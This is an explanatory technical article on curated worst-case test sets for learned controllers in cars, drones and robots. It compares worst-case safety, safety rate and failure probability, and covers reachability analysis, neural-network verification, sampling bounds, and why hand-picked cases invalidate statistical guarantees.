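# Curated worst-case test sets as stand-ins for the safety of learned controllers

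## What a worst-case test set is meant to measure

A learned controller is software that runs a machine using a rule learned in training rather than specified by an engineer. Researchers and companies build such controllers for self-driving cars, walking robots and aircraft. Before putting a controller into use, developers want to know whether it will stay safe in every situation it may meet. There are far too many situations to test one by one, so developers often use a fixed set of cases chosen for difficulty or danger. This is a curated test set, and the controller's score on it is a surrogate metric, which developers use in place of a safety quantity they cannot compute.

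How well the score stands in depends on which safety quantity one has in mind. At least three go by the name.

### Policies, starts and failures

A policy is the trained rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the machine senses to what it does. A starting condition is everything fixed before a run begins: positions, speeds and, where they vary, physical parameters such as road friction. The policy acts, the machine moves, and the policy acts again on what the machine now senses, until the run ends. One such run, in simulation or on hardware, is called a rollout. Where other road users matter, a scenario consists of the starting condition and their behaviour during the run.

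*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) defines a failure as any violation of a safety requirement that the developers wrote down beforehand. For a car following another car, the requirement might be that the gap never reaches zero. A single violation at any moment makes the whole rollout a failure.

From some starting states, no policy could stay safe. A starting state is survivable, or "feasible" in the technical literature, if at least one policy could stay safe from it.

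### A braking example

Suppose a car comes up behind another at a closing speed of v = 15 m/s, and the car ahead holds its speed. To avoid a collision, the rear car has to slow to the lead car's speed before the gap closes. Braking at a constant rate a takes v/a seconds, and the closing speed averages v/2 over that time, so the gap shrinks by v²/(2a). On a dry road, where a is about 8 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of 14.1 m. On ice, where a is 2 m/s², it needs 56.3 m.

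If a learned policy brakes as hard as the road allows but half a second late, the car closes another 7.5 m before it starts braking.

| Start | Gap needed, prompt braking | Gap needed, late policy | Prompt braking | Late policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m, dry | 14.1 m | 21.6 m | safe | safe |
| 60 m, ice | 56.3 m | 63.8 m | safe | hits at 3.9 m/s |
| 40 m, ice | 56.3 m | 63.8 m | hits at 8.1 m/s | hits at 9.7 m/s |

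Only the start at 60 m on ice exposes the late policy's fault. At 40 m on a dry road, the policy avoids a crash despite its delay. At 40 m on ice, every policy crashes, so a crash there is no evidence against this one. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar car-following task, with varying grip and closing speed, to separate survivable starts from unsurvivable ones.

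Test designers try to stay within this informative band. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) grade cases in which another car cuts in by the least deceleration that avoids a collision. They sort the cases into five levels, from trivial to infeasible, and draw no tests from either end. In the braking example, the least deceleration is 2.8 m/s² from 40 m and 1.9 m/s² from 60 m, but difficulty depends on the road as well as the starting distance. Stopping from 60 m on ice uses 94% of the available grip, while stopping from 40 m uses 35% on a dry road and would take 141% on ice. A test set that varies the distance but not the friction would therefore miss the fault.

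"Every policy crashes" also assumes that the car can only brake. The car that starts 40 m back on ice has 2.7 s before contact if it does not slow down. If it used all of its 2 m/s² of grip to steer, it could in theory move about 3.6 m sideways in that time, roughly a lane's width, and finish the shift without sliding further. The start would therefore be survivable if the lane alongside were empty.

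UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems, forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) explains that the regulation separates preventable from unpreventable collisions by simulating a skilled and attentive human driver. When a slower car cuts in and holds its speed, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s, provided the sideways movement was visible for long enough. This is the same braking calculation with a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a short delay. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, the threshold is 1.6 s, or 24 m. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road could therefore avoid a collision after a cut-in at 20 m, but this clause does not require it to. On ice, the clause may require the system to avoid a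 collision that it cannot avoid, because the formula has no term for grip, though the regulation acknowledges that systems may not fully meet the requirement in conditions other than those it describes.

### Three quantities called safety

Let F(π, θ) be 1 if the rollout of policy π from starting condition θ ends in failure, and 0 if it stays safe. Let Θ be the set of all starting conditions the machine may encounter, S the set of survivable ones among them, and T the set of starting conditions in a test set.

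The worst case asks whether any survivable start leads to failure:

W(π) = max F(π, θ), over all θ in S

W is 0 if a policy succeeds from every start in S, the set of starts from which success is possible, and 1 otherwise. Including even one impossible start would make W equal 1 for every policy, and, as So and colleagues point out, all policies would then look equally optimal.

The safety rate is the share of tested starts from which the policy stays safe:

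R(π, T) = (number of θ in T with F(π, θ) = 0) / (number of θ in T)

The failure probability is the chance of failure per run in real use. It weights each start by its exposure p(θ), meaning how often that start occurs:

P(π) = Σ p(θ) × F(π, θ), over all θ in Θ

For continuous quantities such as gap and speed, the sum becomes an integral. The sum should include starting conditions from which nobody could avoid a crash, because those crashes still count.

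The late-braking policy shows how much the three measures can differ. Suppose that gaps range evenly from 30 m to 100 m, that roads are either dry or icy, and that one run in a thousand happens on ice. On ice, the policy fails from survivable starts between 56.3 m and 63.8 m, so W = 1 and the policy is unsafe in the worst-case sense. A test set that covers the survivable starts evenly on both surfaces gives a safety rate of about 93%. The failure probability is about 0.0005, and most of that comes from icy starts where no braking could have prevented failure. A curated set drawn entirely from the band where the policy is at fault would give a safety rate of zero. These figures are all correct, but they measure different things, so "93% safe" tells a reader very little without a description of the test set.

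Published benchmarks can have the same problem. So and colleagues compute their safety rate over starts that at least one of the methods they compared survived in at least one training run, and they weight those starts by a base distribution chosen for each task. In one toy task, that distribution puts 90% of starts in an easy region, 0.01% in a hard one and the rest in an impossible one. A policy that survived every easy start but no hard one would still score 99.99%. The paper therefore adds a separate measure, computed only on starts that a standard training method never made safe.

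Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) give a braking example in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. They took a set of starting states that should be safe for a car that can brake at 8 m/s², then simulated a car that can brake at only 3 m/s². The failures lay in a small region near the edge of the set, and the failure probability was 0.00845. Because they spread the probability evenly over the set, this figure is the fraction of the set from which the car fails. Converting it to a failure rate on the road would require knowing how often drivers are near that edge.

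Even the term "safety rate" varies in meaning between papers. *SABLAS* (2022), a paper on learning safe control, defines the absolute safety rate as the proportion of time that the system spends outside the dangerous set. A ten-second run with a tenth of a second in collision would score 99% by that definition, but it counts as a failed run under the definition used here. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts an episode as safe only if every state in it meets every constraint, and reports the largest violation alongside the share of safe episodes. Reporting both is better, since the share alone doesn't show how severe the violations were.

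### Why failing and passing carry different weight

A curated set T of survivable starts is a subset of S, and the worst result on a subset can never exceed the worst result on the whole:

max F(π, θ) over T ≤ max F(π, θ) over S

If the policy fails anywhere in T, then W = 1. A single failure on a survivable start disproves worst-case safety, however many other starts the policy handles well. If the policy passes everything in T, the left side of the inequality is 0, and the right side can still be 0 or 1. Corso and colleagues note that, in testing generally, a counterexample shows that a system violates a safety property, but proving by sampling that no failures exist may take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples.

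To conclude anything from a clean pass, one has to assume something about untested starts. In the braking example, physics provides that assumption, because a policy that always brakes half a second late and passes at 70 m on ice will also pass at 80 m. The same inference is not justified for a neural network, since nothing in its training forces its reaction at 80 m to resemble its reaction at 70 m.

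Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that a vehicle that passes one case will, with high probability, pass any case within a certain distance of it, and that this distance shrinks as the cases get harder. From this they calculate how many passed cases are needed to certify a competency at a chosen level of confidence. In their cut-in example, however, they set the probability of no hidden failure near a passed case to 1, which assumes what one wants to find out. The resulting confidence is a fair summary of coverage but weaker evidence about a policy that may behave erratically between test points.

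A policy that copes with hard cases may still fail on easy ones. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes occurred without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Most driving is ordinary, so most crashes could be ordinary even if ordinary driving were much safer, but the figure still counts against treating success on hard cases as proof of success on easy ones.

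Survivability has an asymmetry of its own. If the same start and the same actions always produce the same run, one safe rollout proves a start survivable. A failed rollout proves nothing, since a better policy might have managed. Any list of survivable starts is therefore likely to be too short, and the starts missing from it tend to be those that defeated every policy tried so far. Leaving them out flatters everyone's safety rate. (How to find survivable starts that are also hard is a research problem in itself.)

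### Three jobs for one set

Developers use curated sets to choose between versions of a policy, estimate a failure probability and decide whether to deploy. A set that is good for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

Training usually produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and someone has to pick one. For this purpose, the score only has to put the checkpoints in the right order. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) frames the problem this way for robot arms, seeking a score that ranks checkpoints in the same order as their success in deployment, whatever its actual value. A test set that made every checkpoint look ten times worse than it is would still rank them correctly, as long as it affected them all equally. The set does need cases on which the checkpoints differ. Starts at 40 m on ice or at 90 m on a dry road don't help, because every checkpoint gets the same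 result.

Ranking checkpoints correctly is harder than it sounds. Kim and colleagues ranked 12 checkpoints per training run on eight simulated tasks. One common score, the average squared difference between the policy's actions and those in recorded successful demonstrations, had a mean correlation of −0.22 with the true ranking, no better than guessing. Their own score reached 0.83. They measured task success rather than safety, but a safety score can also look reasonable, take little compute and still pick the wrong checkpoint.

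Small samples are also a problem. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* used ten episodes to choose each checkpoint and 1,000 to evaluate the one chosen. A policy that fails in one episode out of twenty has about a 60% chance of completing ten independent episodes without failing. Ten episodes can therefore rule out a very bad checkpoint but are too few to distinguish between two decent ones.

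Estimating a failure probability requires much more. The absolute number matters, so the tester must know how often each case occurs in real use and how the selection of cases distorted that frequency. A count of failures on hand-picked hard cases provides neither. The cases must also be new to the policy. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) makes this a formal condition of its guarantee, requiring that the controller be neither designed nor adapted using the scenarios that validate it. Picking a checkpoint is a form of adaptation, so if a set was used to pick one, the winning checkpoint's score on that set will tend to be too favorable. A reliable estimate needs a test set that played no part in training or checkpoint selection.

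Before a controller is deployed, somebody has to judge what level of risk is acceptable and show evidence that the controller meets it. A crash on a survivable and foreseeable case in a curated set is a good reason to stop deployment, but passing the whole set is a much weaker reason to approve it. Liu and colleagues hold that predetermined scenarios alone are insufficient. They pair their pass-or-fail competency test with an estimate of the crash rate in simulated natural traffic, partly because answering "How safe is safe enough?" requires a rate.

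International rules have moved in a similar direction. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which require vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must support their case with simulation, track testing and real-world trials, and must keep monitoring the vehicles after release. GlobalAutoRegs, a regulation-tracking site, published a record of the March session on the drafts that describes them as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, its overall safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Under such rules, a worst-case test set is only part of the evidence, and the manufacturer must justify what passing it shows about safety.

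## Theory: why every starting condition cannot be checked

A developer who could run a policy from every starting condition would not need a curated test set, because counting the failures would establish the worst case directly. Every method that avoids this exhaustive count involves a trade-off.

### How grids grow

The state of a small drone has 12 variables: three for position, three for orientation, and the rate of change of each. With ten values per variable, a full grid has 10^12 points. At a millisecond per rollout, running one from every point would take 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. Ten thousand processors could finish in 28 hours, but adding four more variables, such as payload mass, battery voltage, wind speed and wind direction, would bring the time back to 32 years. Each new variable multiplies the number of points by ten, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality.

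Ten values per variable is also coarse. In the braking example, ten evenly spaced gaps from 30 m to 100 m are 7.8 m apart, while the band of icy starts where the late policy is at fault is 7.5 m wide. A grid that begins at 30 m has a point inside the band, at 61.1 m, but a grid shifted by 2.8 m misses it. Halving the spacing would remove that risk, but with 12 variables it would multiply the number of rollouts by 4,096.

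The number of scenarios grows even faster, because other road users keep acting during the run. If another driver picks one of three actions each second for ten seconds, there are 59,049 possible behaviours for every starting condition. With two such drivers, there are about 3.5 billion. Checking every case is possible only when the starting conditions are few and discrete.

### Working backwards from failure

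Hamilton-Jacobi reachability avoids separate runs by starting from the failures and working backwards in time. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure, with zero or less meaning that the machine has already failed. Let V(x, k) be the smallest such distance over the rest of the run, from step k onwards, if the controller acts as well as possible. At the last step V equals l. For earlier steps, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, give the rule

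V(x, k) = min( l(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state, k + 1) )

Here u is the control action and d is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The rule takes the best action against the worst disturbance, then checks whether the machine has already failed. Once the calculation reaches the first step, every state with V above zero is survivable. The remaining states form the backward reachable tube. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) defines this tube as the exact set of states from which the worst disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does.

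In the braking example, the state is the gap and the closing speed, and l is the gap. One calculation covers every gap and speed on the grid. Its first backward step marks the states from which the gap reaches zero within one step even under full braking. The marked region then grows until its edge settles on the curve gap = v²/(2a), which gives 14.1 m at 15 m/s on a dry road.

The result is the set S of survivable starts. To examine a particular policy, the developer replaces the best action with the policy's own action, and the same calculation yields the starts from which that policy stays safe. This would determine W(π) for the modelled machine, to within the grid's resolution.

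The computer has to store V at every grid point, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Weekly and Bayen wrote a fast solver for graphics processors and timed it on a pursuit problem with four state variables. With 31 values per variable, the solver took 16 milliseconds on a grid of about 920,000 cells. With 51 values, it took 0.22 seconds on 6.8 million cells. For a 12-variable drone at 31 values each, the grid would have about 8 × 10^17 cells. Storing one four-byte number per cell would take 3 million terabytes, and at the same speed per cell the calculation would take more than 400 years. Weekly and Bayen note that their work does not change the exponential growth. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, put the practical limit of grid methods at about five variables,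 and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts it at five or six.

One way past the limit is to train a neural network to approximate V, so that no table is needed. Feng and colleagues did this for systems with up to 80 variables. On their 80-variable benchmark, which has a known exact answer, the network had a false-positive rate of 2.1%, meaning it classified some failing starts as safe. The network therefore scales, but its results need to be checked by another method.

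### What smoothness buys

A single test could cover many starts if nearby starts always gave similar results. Define the margin m(θ) of a rollout as the smallest distance to failure at any moment during the run, and suppose that the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance between starts:

|m(θ) − m(θ′)| ≤ L × ‖θ − θ′‖

A test at θ with margin m then proves that every start in the ball of radius m/L around θ is also safe, because the margin cannot reach zero over a shorter distance. If such balls covered the whole space, the check would be complete.

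The number of balls needed to cover the space depends on the radius r = m/L and the number of variables d. If each variable is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the space has volume 1 and a ball has volume c × r^d, where c is about 1.34 for 12 variables. Covering the space therefore takes at least 1/(c × r^d) balls, and more in practice because balls overlap. With 12 variables, the minimum is about 3,000 tests for a radius of 0.5, 13 million for 0.25, and 750 billion for 0.1. Smoothness therefore greatly reduces the number of tests when margins are wide and L is small, but otherwise the number is close to that of the grid.

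Near the edge of the policy's safe set, the margin m approaches zero and the balls shrink toward zero radius, so no finite number of them can cover the set all the way to its edge. A developer has to leave a strip along the edge uncertified. The hard but survivable cases, where testing matters most, tend to lie in that strip.

L can be large even for simple physics. From 70 m on ice, the late policy stops closing the gap with 6.2 m to spare. Its margin changes by 1 m for each metre of initial gap, so the test covers gaps down to 63.8 m. But the margin also changes by about 8 m for each 1 m/s of closing speed, so the same test covers an increase of less than 0.8 m/s. Grip has an even larger effect near an available deceleration of 2 m/s², where the margin changes by 28 m for each 1 m/s² of grip, compared with 1.8 m on a dry road. A bound that holds on both surfaces has to use the larger figure.

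With contact, there may be no finite L. A walking robot's foot may clear a step or catch on it depending on a millimetre of height, and the margin jumps between the two cases. For neural networks, L usually exists but is hard to determine. Multiplying the largest stretch of each layer gives a safe value, but it is often too large to be useful, and it compounds over repeated steps. If one step of the machine and its controller can stretch a difference by 10%, a hundred steps can stretch it by a factor of almost 14,000. The actual stretch may be far smaller, but a certificate has to use a provable value.

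### Proofs about neural controllers

Formal verification tries to prove that a policy stays safe from every start in a region, including the infinitely many that nobody tests. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function and easy to check. But a network with 100 units can have up to 2^100 patterns, or about 10^30. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Proofs for particular networks can still be fast, since good tools discard most patterns without checking them one by one.

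The usual compromise is to compute a set larger than the set of states the machine can actually reach. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verification tool, describes how the tool starts from a box of states, computes bounds guaranteed to contain every state the machine could reach one step later, and then repeats the process from those bounds. If the bounds never include a failure state, the whole box is safe. If they do, the result is inconclusive, because the machine may be unable to reach the failure states within them.

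The excess grows with every step. Suppose a controller halves a deviation x at each step by applying a correction of −0.5x, and x starts between −1 and 1. A crude tool bounds x and the correction separately, ignoring the link between them, so it puts the next value of x between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps its bounds are ±58, although the true deviation is at most 0.001. Better tools keep track of such links, but some error remains and compounds. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a verified drug-delivery controller, gives this as the reason that tools that follow a controller and machine forward through time can prove safety only over a limited number of steps. Cutting the initial box into smaller ones tightens the bounds, but the number of boxes grows with the number of variables, as it did for grids.

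In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) trained controllers to make their safety easier to prove. They rewarded a controller for having tight bounds, gradually lengthened the proved horizon, and trained extra controllers for starts where the proof failed. The table gives the number of steps over which they could prove safety from every start in the chosen region, next to the best figure among the six existing methods they compared.

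| Task | State variables | Steps proved by Wu and colleagues | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Driving among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Drone in three dimensions, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 |

Episodes lasted 500 steps, so even the longest proof covered less than a sixth of an episode. Training time rose steeply with the length of the proof. On the 12-variable drone, 20 rounds of training on a single region took 31 seconds with a five-step proof and 404 seconds with an eight-step one. Reusing earlier calculations cut the eight-step time to 50 seconds, which helped make 15-step proofs possible.

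In the lane-following tests, all six existing methods stayed safe over full episodes from at least 99.9% of 10 million sampled starts, yet none was proved safe from every start for more than eight steps. Loose bounds may explain part of this gap. But every one of those policies also failed from at least a few sampled starts, so no sound tool could have proved them safe over a whole episode.

The proofs also assume that the machine's dynamics are known and take the form of a ReLU network, so they apply to the real drone only as far as that network matches it. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its method learns a model of the dynamics from recorded runs, measures the model's prediction errors, and widens the reachable sets to allow for them. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, the resulting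 policy kept a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while no competing method had a useful guarantee beyond 20.

The price is a weaker kind of guarantee. Ma and colleagues' lower limit on the probability of safety is

(share of test runs verified safe − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

with N = 2,000 test runs, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if all 2,000 runs pass, the formula gives only 83%. More data and a stricter α would raise that figure, but it is a long way from a proof, and a long way from the failure rates anyone would accept on a road. A guarantee can also come too cheaply. In the drone tasks, two rival methods had long safe horizons because their drones had learned to stay more or less where they were.

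Some proofs cover unlimited time. They rely on finding a set of states that contains no failures and that the policy never leaves, which can be shown by checking a single step from every state in the set. Wu and colleagues report that this approach has been extremely hard to use beyond the simplest dynamics. *Vancomycert* cites a partial exception for airborne collision avoidance, where researchers first proved that a range of actions keeps the aircraft safe forever, then verified that the network always chooses an action within that range. This splits the problem well, but somebody still has to find the safe range.

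### What random runs can prove

Random sampling gives up on the worst case and bounds the failure probability P instead. Suppose a tester draws n starts independently, each with the frequency it has in real use, and the policy passes every run. The chance of a clean record is (1 − P)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of P at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − P)^n = 0.05, so P = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

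The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If P were above this limit, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time.

To show a failure rate below one in a million, a tester therefore needs about 3 million runs without a failure. At a millisecond each, these take 50 minutes, compared with 32 years for the grid, and the number of runs needed does not depend on the number of state variables. The runs do not rule out a small failure region, however. A set of 10,000 random runs would miss a region with an exposure of one in a million 99% of the time, but a fleet that makes 100 million runs a year would hit it about 100 times a year.

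The proof for Wu and colleagues' 12-variable drone covers 15 steps from every start in the region. The drone also had no failures in full 500-step episodes from 10 million sampled starts. If those starts were drawn independently, its failure probability, averaged over the starting region, is below 3 in 10 million at 95% confidence. Unlike the proof, this bound covers the whole episode, but it still allows for rare failures.

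When some runs fail, the corresponding limit is the Clopper-Pearson bound. With k failures in n runs, it is the largest q for which seeing k or fewer failures still has a probability of at least 5%:

Σ C(n, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(n−i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. For k = 0 the sum has a single term, so the formula reduces to the one above. The limits for rare failures are roughly as follows.

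| Failures seen | 95% upper limit | Runs needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17.0 million |

The tester has to fix the number of runs, n, in advance. A tester who sees a failure and keeps adding runs until the limit looks acceptable gets several chances at a 5% error, so the true error rate is higher than 5%.

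Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, derive this bound for robots and stress that it assumes little. It holds for any kind of policy, for sudden contacts and for uncertain friction, which defeat arguments that rely on smoothness. But it requires independent runs and a simulator that matches reality exactly. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that no simulator quite does, and they provide wider bounds that allow for a stated amount of mismatch.

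Using the same runs to pick the best of several policies also requires a correction. The simplest divides the 5% by the number of policies. With 12 checkpoints, each would need about 5.5 million clean runs instead of 3 million to support the one-in-a-million claim.

### Checking a learned safe set

The same arithmetic can correct neural approximations of V, whose errors nobody can bound directly. Lin and Bansal simulated three cars that had to avoid one another, a problem with nine state variables. A trained network assigned each start a value, and starts above a chosen threshold formed the claimed safe set. They drew N random starts from that set, ran the learned policy from each, and counted the k failures.

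Lin and Bansal then derived a guarantee in two ways. Scenario optimization solves a design problem subject to a random sample of its constraints, and bounds the chance that the solution violates a new constraint. Here each sampled start is a constraint, and the method discards the k that failed, which weakens the guarantee. Conformal prediction ranks runs by score. If a new run comes from the same distribution as the N sampled ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so its average chance of failure is at most (k + 1)/(N + 1). Lin and Bansal proved that for this purpose both methods lead to the same binomial sum as the Clopper-Pearson bound.

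For one claimed safe set, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, so at least 99.979% of the set is safe, with 90% confidence. The set is unsafe in the worst-case sense because some runs failed, but the guarantee only limits the share of the set that fails.

Raising the threshold removes failures but also shrinks the set. For most of their results, Lin and Bansal allowed only a 10^-16 chance that the guarantee is wrong. At that level, n runs without a failure limit the failure rate to about 37/n instead of 3/n, so 3,684,118 such runs support 99.999% safety. The set that met this standard covered 0.56 of the state space, and accepting 99.974% safety raised the coverage to 0.81. The larger set is far more useful to a controller that has to stay inside it, but it allows a failure rate 26 times as high.

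Lin and Bansal also used a worst-case score to choose between checkpoints. After retraining the network on rollout outcomes, they kept the checkpoint that gave the lowest value to the most overrated failing start in a validation set. They treated this score as a proxy for how much safe volume they could recover, and certified the result with the random sampling method. For a simulated rocket landing among no-go zones, the share certified at 99.99% safety rose from 0 to 0.19.

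Feng and colleagues applied the same check to their own networks, allowing a failure rate of up to 1%. For a 13-variable drone that has to fly through a gate, they certified 3.65% of the state space, while neither rival method had any certifiable set. The figure is small mostly because the drone must keep its vertical speed within limits, and gravity makes that impossible from the vast majority of random starts. If starts were drawn evenly from the whole state space, most runs would therefore be useless for judging the policy.

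### Why hand-picked cases void the bounds

This waste is a good reason to choose cases by hand. In the braking example, the icy band where the late policy is at fault has an exposure of about one in 9,300. A tester drawing starts at their natural frequency would need about 28,000 runs for a 95% chance of hitting that band at least once, but one who suspects a problem on ice can find the fault in one run.

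However, that single run cannot go into the formulas above. The expression (1 − P)^n can multiply the same probability n times only because every run is a fresh draw from real use. Suppose a tester instead chooses 3 million starts on dry roads, with gaps of 30 m or more. The late policy passes them all, so the formula would put its failure probability below one in a million. The true probability is about 0.0005, which is 500 times that limit.

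Conformal prediction fails for the same reason. If somebody picked the other runs for their difficulty, a new run is not equally likely to land at each place in the ranking. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) explicitly assume that the trajectories sampled from each start in training are representative of those in deployment. They call this assumption trivial, and it may be for a fixed policy in an accurate simulator. A curated set violates a related requirement, that the starts themselves be representative. Adding more cases of the same kind doesn't help, because a thousand slight variations on one dangerous cut-in are far from equivalent to a thousand independent draws from traffic.

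A tester can still focus on hard cases while drawing starts at random. If the tester defines a hard region H in advance and draws starts within it at random, in proportion to their exposure, the bounds hold for H. In the braking example, survivable icy starts make up about 0.06% of all runs. A policy that passes 3,000 random draws from them has a failure rate there of at most 0.1%, at 95% confidence. These starts would then add at most about 6 in 10 million to its overall failure probability.

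That result costs a thousandth of what 3 million general runs would, but it covers only H. The full failure probability is

P(π) = p(H) × (failure rate inside H) + (1 − p(H)) × (failure rate outside H)

where p(H) is the exposure of the region. The 3,000 icy runs leave the second term untouched, and it covers 99.94% of driving. Bounding that term to one in a million still takes about 3 million runs, or an independent argument that ordinary driving is safe. The first term is only as good as the estimate of p(H): if ice is ten times as common as the tester believes, its contribution to the failure probability is ten times as large. Reweighting methods, which adjust results on hard cases for how often those cases occur, depend on the same exposure data.

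## Selection experiments: finding cases that are hard but survivable

A tester who wants to concentrate on hard starts has to find them first, and they must be starts that a better policy could survive. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error, capture this with regret: the gap between a policy's result and the best achievable result from the same start. In the notation used so far,

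regret(π, θ) = F(π, θ) − min F(π′, θ), over all policies π′

Both terms are 0 on an easy start and 1 on an impossible one. Regret equals 1 only where π fails and some other policy would stay safe, so these starts expose a fault in π. One rollout gives the first term, but the second requires the best possible policy, which nobody has. Selection methods differ mainly in how they estimate this second term.

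A start is useful for comparing policies if some survive it and others fail. If a share q of the policies survive, two policies picked independently get different results with probability 2q(1 − q). This probability is 50% when half of the policies survive, 18% when nine in ten do, and zero when all or none do.

Ranking starts by how badly the current policy does finds hard cases, but it does not check whether they are survivable. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, trained camera-based controllers partly on a queue of the starts with the worst safety scores. They note that the queue "effectively becomes fixed once full" if training cannot improve those scores. The rule does not remove unsurvivable starts, so they could stay in the queue permanently.

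A training method called SFL avoids choosing impossible starts by scoring each start as p(1 − p), where p is the current policy's success rate there. Impossible starts score zero because p is zero. But as So and colleagues point out, a survivable start that the policy never survives also scores zero, even though regret is highest there. Another method, FARR, trains a fresh policy on each candidate start to test whether any policy could survive it. This takes a lot of compute and can still misjudge a survivable start as impossible, because some hard starts become learnable only after training on easier ones.

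### Starts on the edge of a safety envelope

If a machine has a good enough physical model, the model itself can show which starts are survivable. Cao, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-model-guided Worst-case Sampling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used a linear model:

next state = A s + B a + model error

Here s is the state, measured from the point where the machine should settle, a is the control action, and A and B are known matrices. From A and B, standard software finds a simple controller, a = K s, and a matrix P for which sᵀPs shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step. The states with sᵀPs ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, which Cao and colleagues call the safety envelope. The design keeps this ellipsoid inside the machine's safety limits. Because sᵀPs only shrinks, a machine that starts inside the envelope stays inside, so every state in the envelope is survivable as long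 as the model error is too small to cancel the shrinkage.

Cao and colleagues define a worst-case start as one exactly on the edge, where sᵀPs = 1. They compute such starts directly, without a search:

1. Find the directions of the ellipsoid's axes and their half-lengths. These come from the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of P, and an eigenvalue λ gives a half-length of 1/√λ.
2. Choose a point on a sphere of radius 1 by setting its angles. A state with n variables needs n − 1 angles.
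3. Stretch the point along each axis by that axis's half-length, then rotate it back into the original coordinates.

Suppose the state were only a cart's position and speed, and the envelope had half-lengths of 0.9 m and 3 m/s with no rotation. An angle of 45° would give a start at 0.64 m and 2.12 m/s. The corner of the surrounding rectangle, at 0.9 m and 3 m/s, has sᵀPs = 2 and lies well outside the envelope. No controller can keep a cart that starts there within its position limit, because it is already at the limit and moving outward at full speed.

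Random sampling from the rectangle produces many starts near such corners. An ellipse fills at most 79% of the rectangle around it, but in four dimensions an ellipsoid fills at most 31% of its box, so at least 69% of random starts lie outside the envelope. The guarantee does not cover these starts, although some are survivable because the envelope is conservative.

The cart-pole task has four variables: the cart's position and speed, and the angle and angular speed of the pole it balances. Cao and colleagues trained controllers on edge starts and on random starts from the surrounding box, and counted the training episodes that broke a safety limit. A violation ended the episode in half of the comparisons, while in the rest the episode continued.

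| Training episodes | Edge starts, ended at violation | Random starts, ended at violation | Edge starts, continued | Random starts, continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 failed | 29 failed | 9 failed | 15 failed |
| 80 | 3 failed | 74 failed | 0 failed | 46 failed |
| 170 | 1 failed | 154 failed | 0 failed | 85 failed |

Cao and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the edge starts excluding many states that no controller could handle. The "worst-case" starts were therefore much easier than the random ones. They are the worst starts within a region where a simple controller already works, and that controller was running throughout, because the learned network only adds a correction to its output. A test set of these starts would reveal little about this combined controller, which failed once in 170 episodes while still learning.

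Training on edge starts worked better than training on random starts. Cao and colleagues mapped the starts from which each trained controller stayed in the envelope, with random friction added. The controller trained on edge starts stayed inside from essentially the whole envelope, while the one trained on random starts did so from a much smaller part of it. The built-in controller seems to matter a great deal. In a simulated drone task, a network without it trained on edge starts for 400 episodes and still could not stay in the envelope from any tested start.

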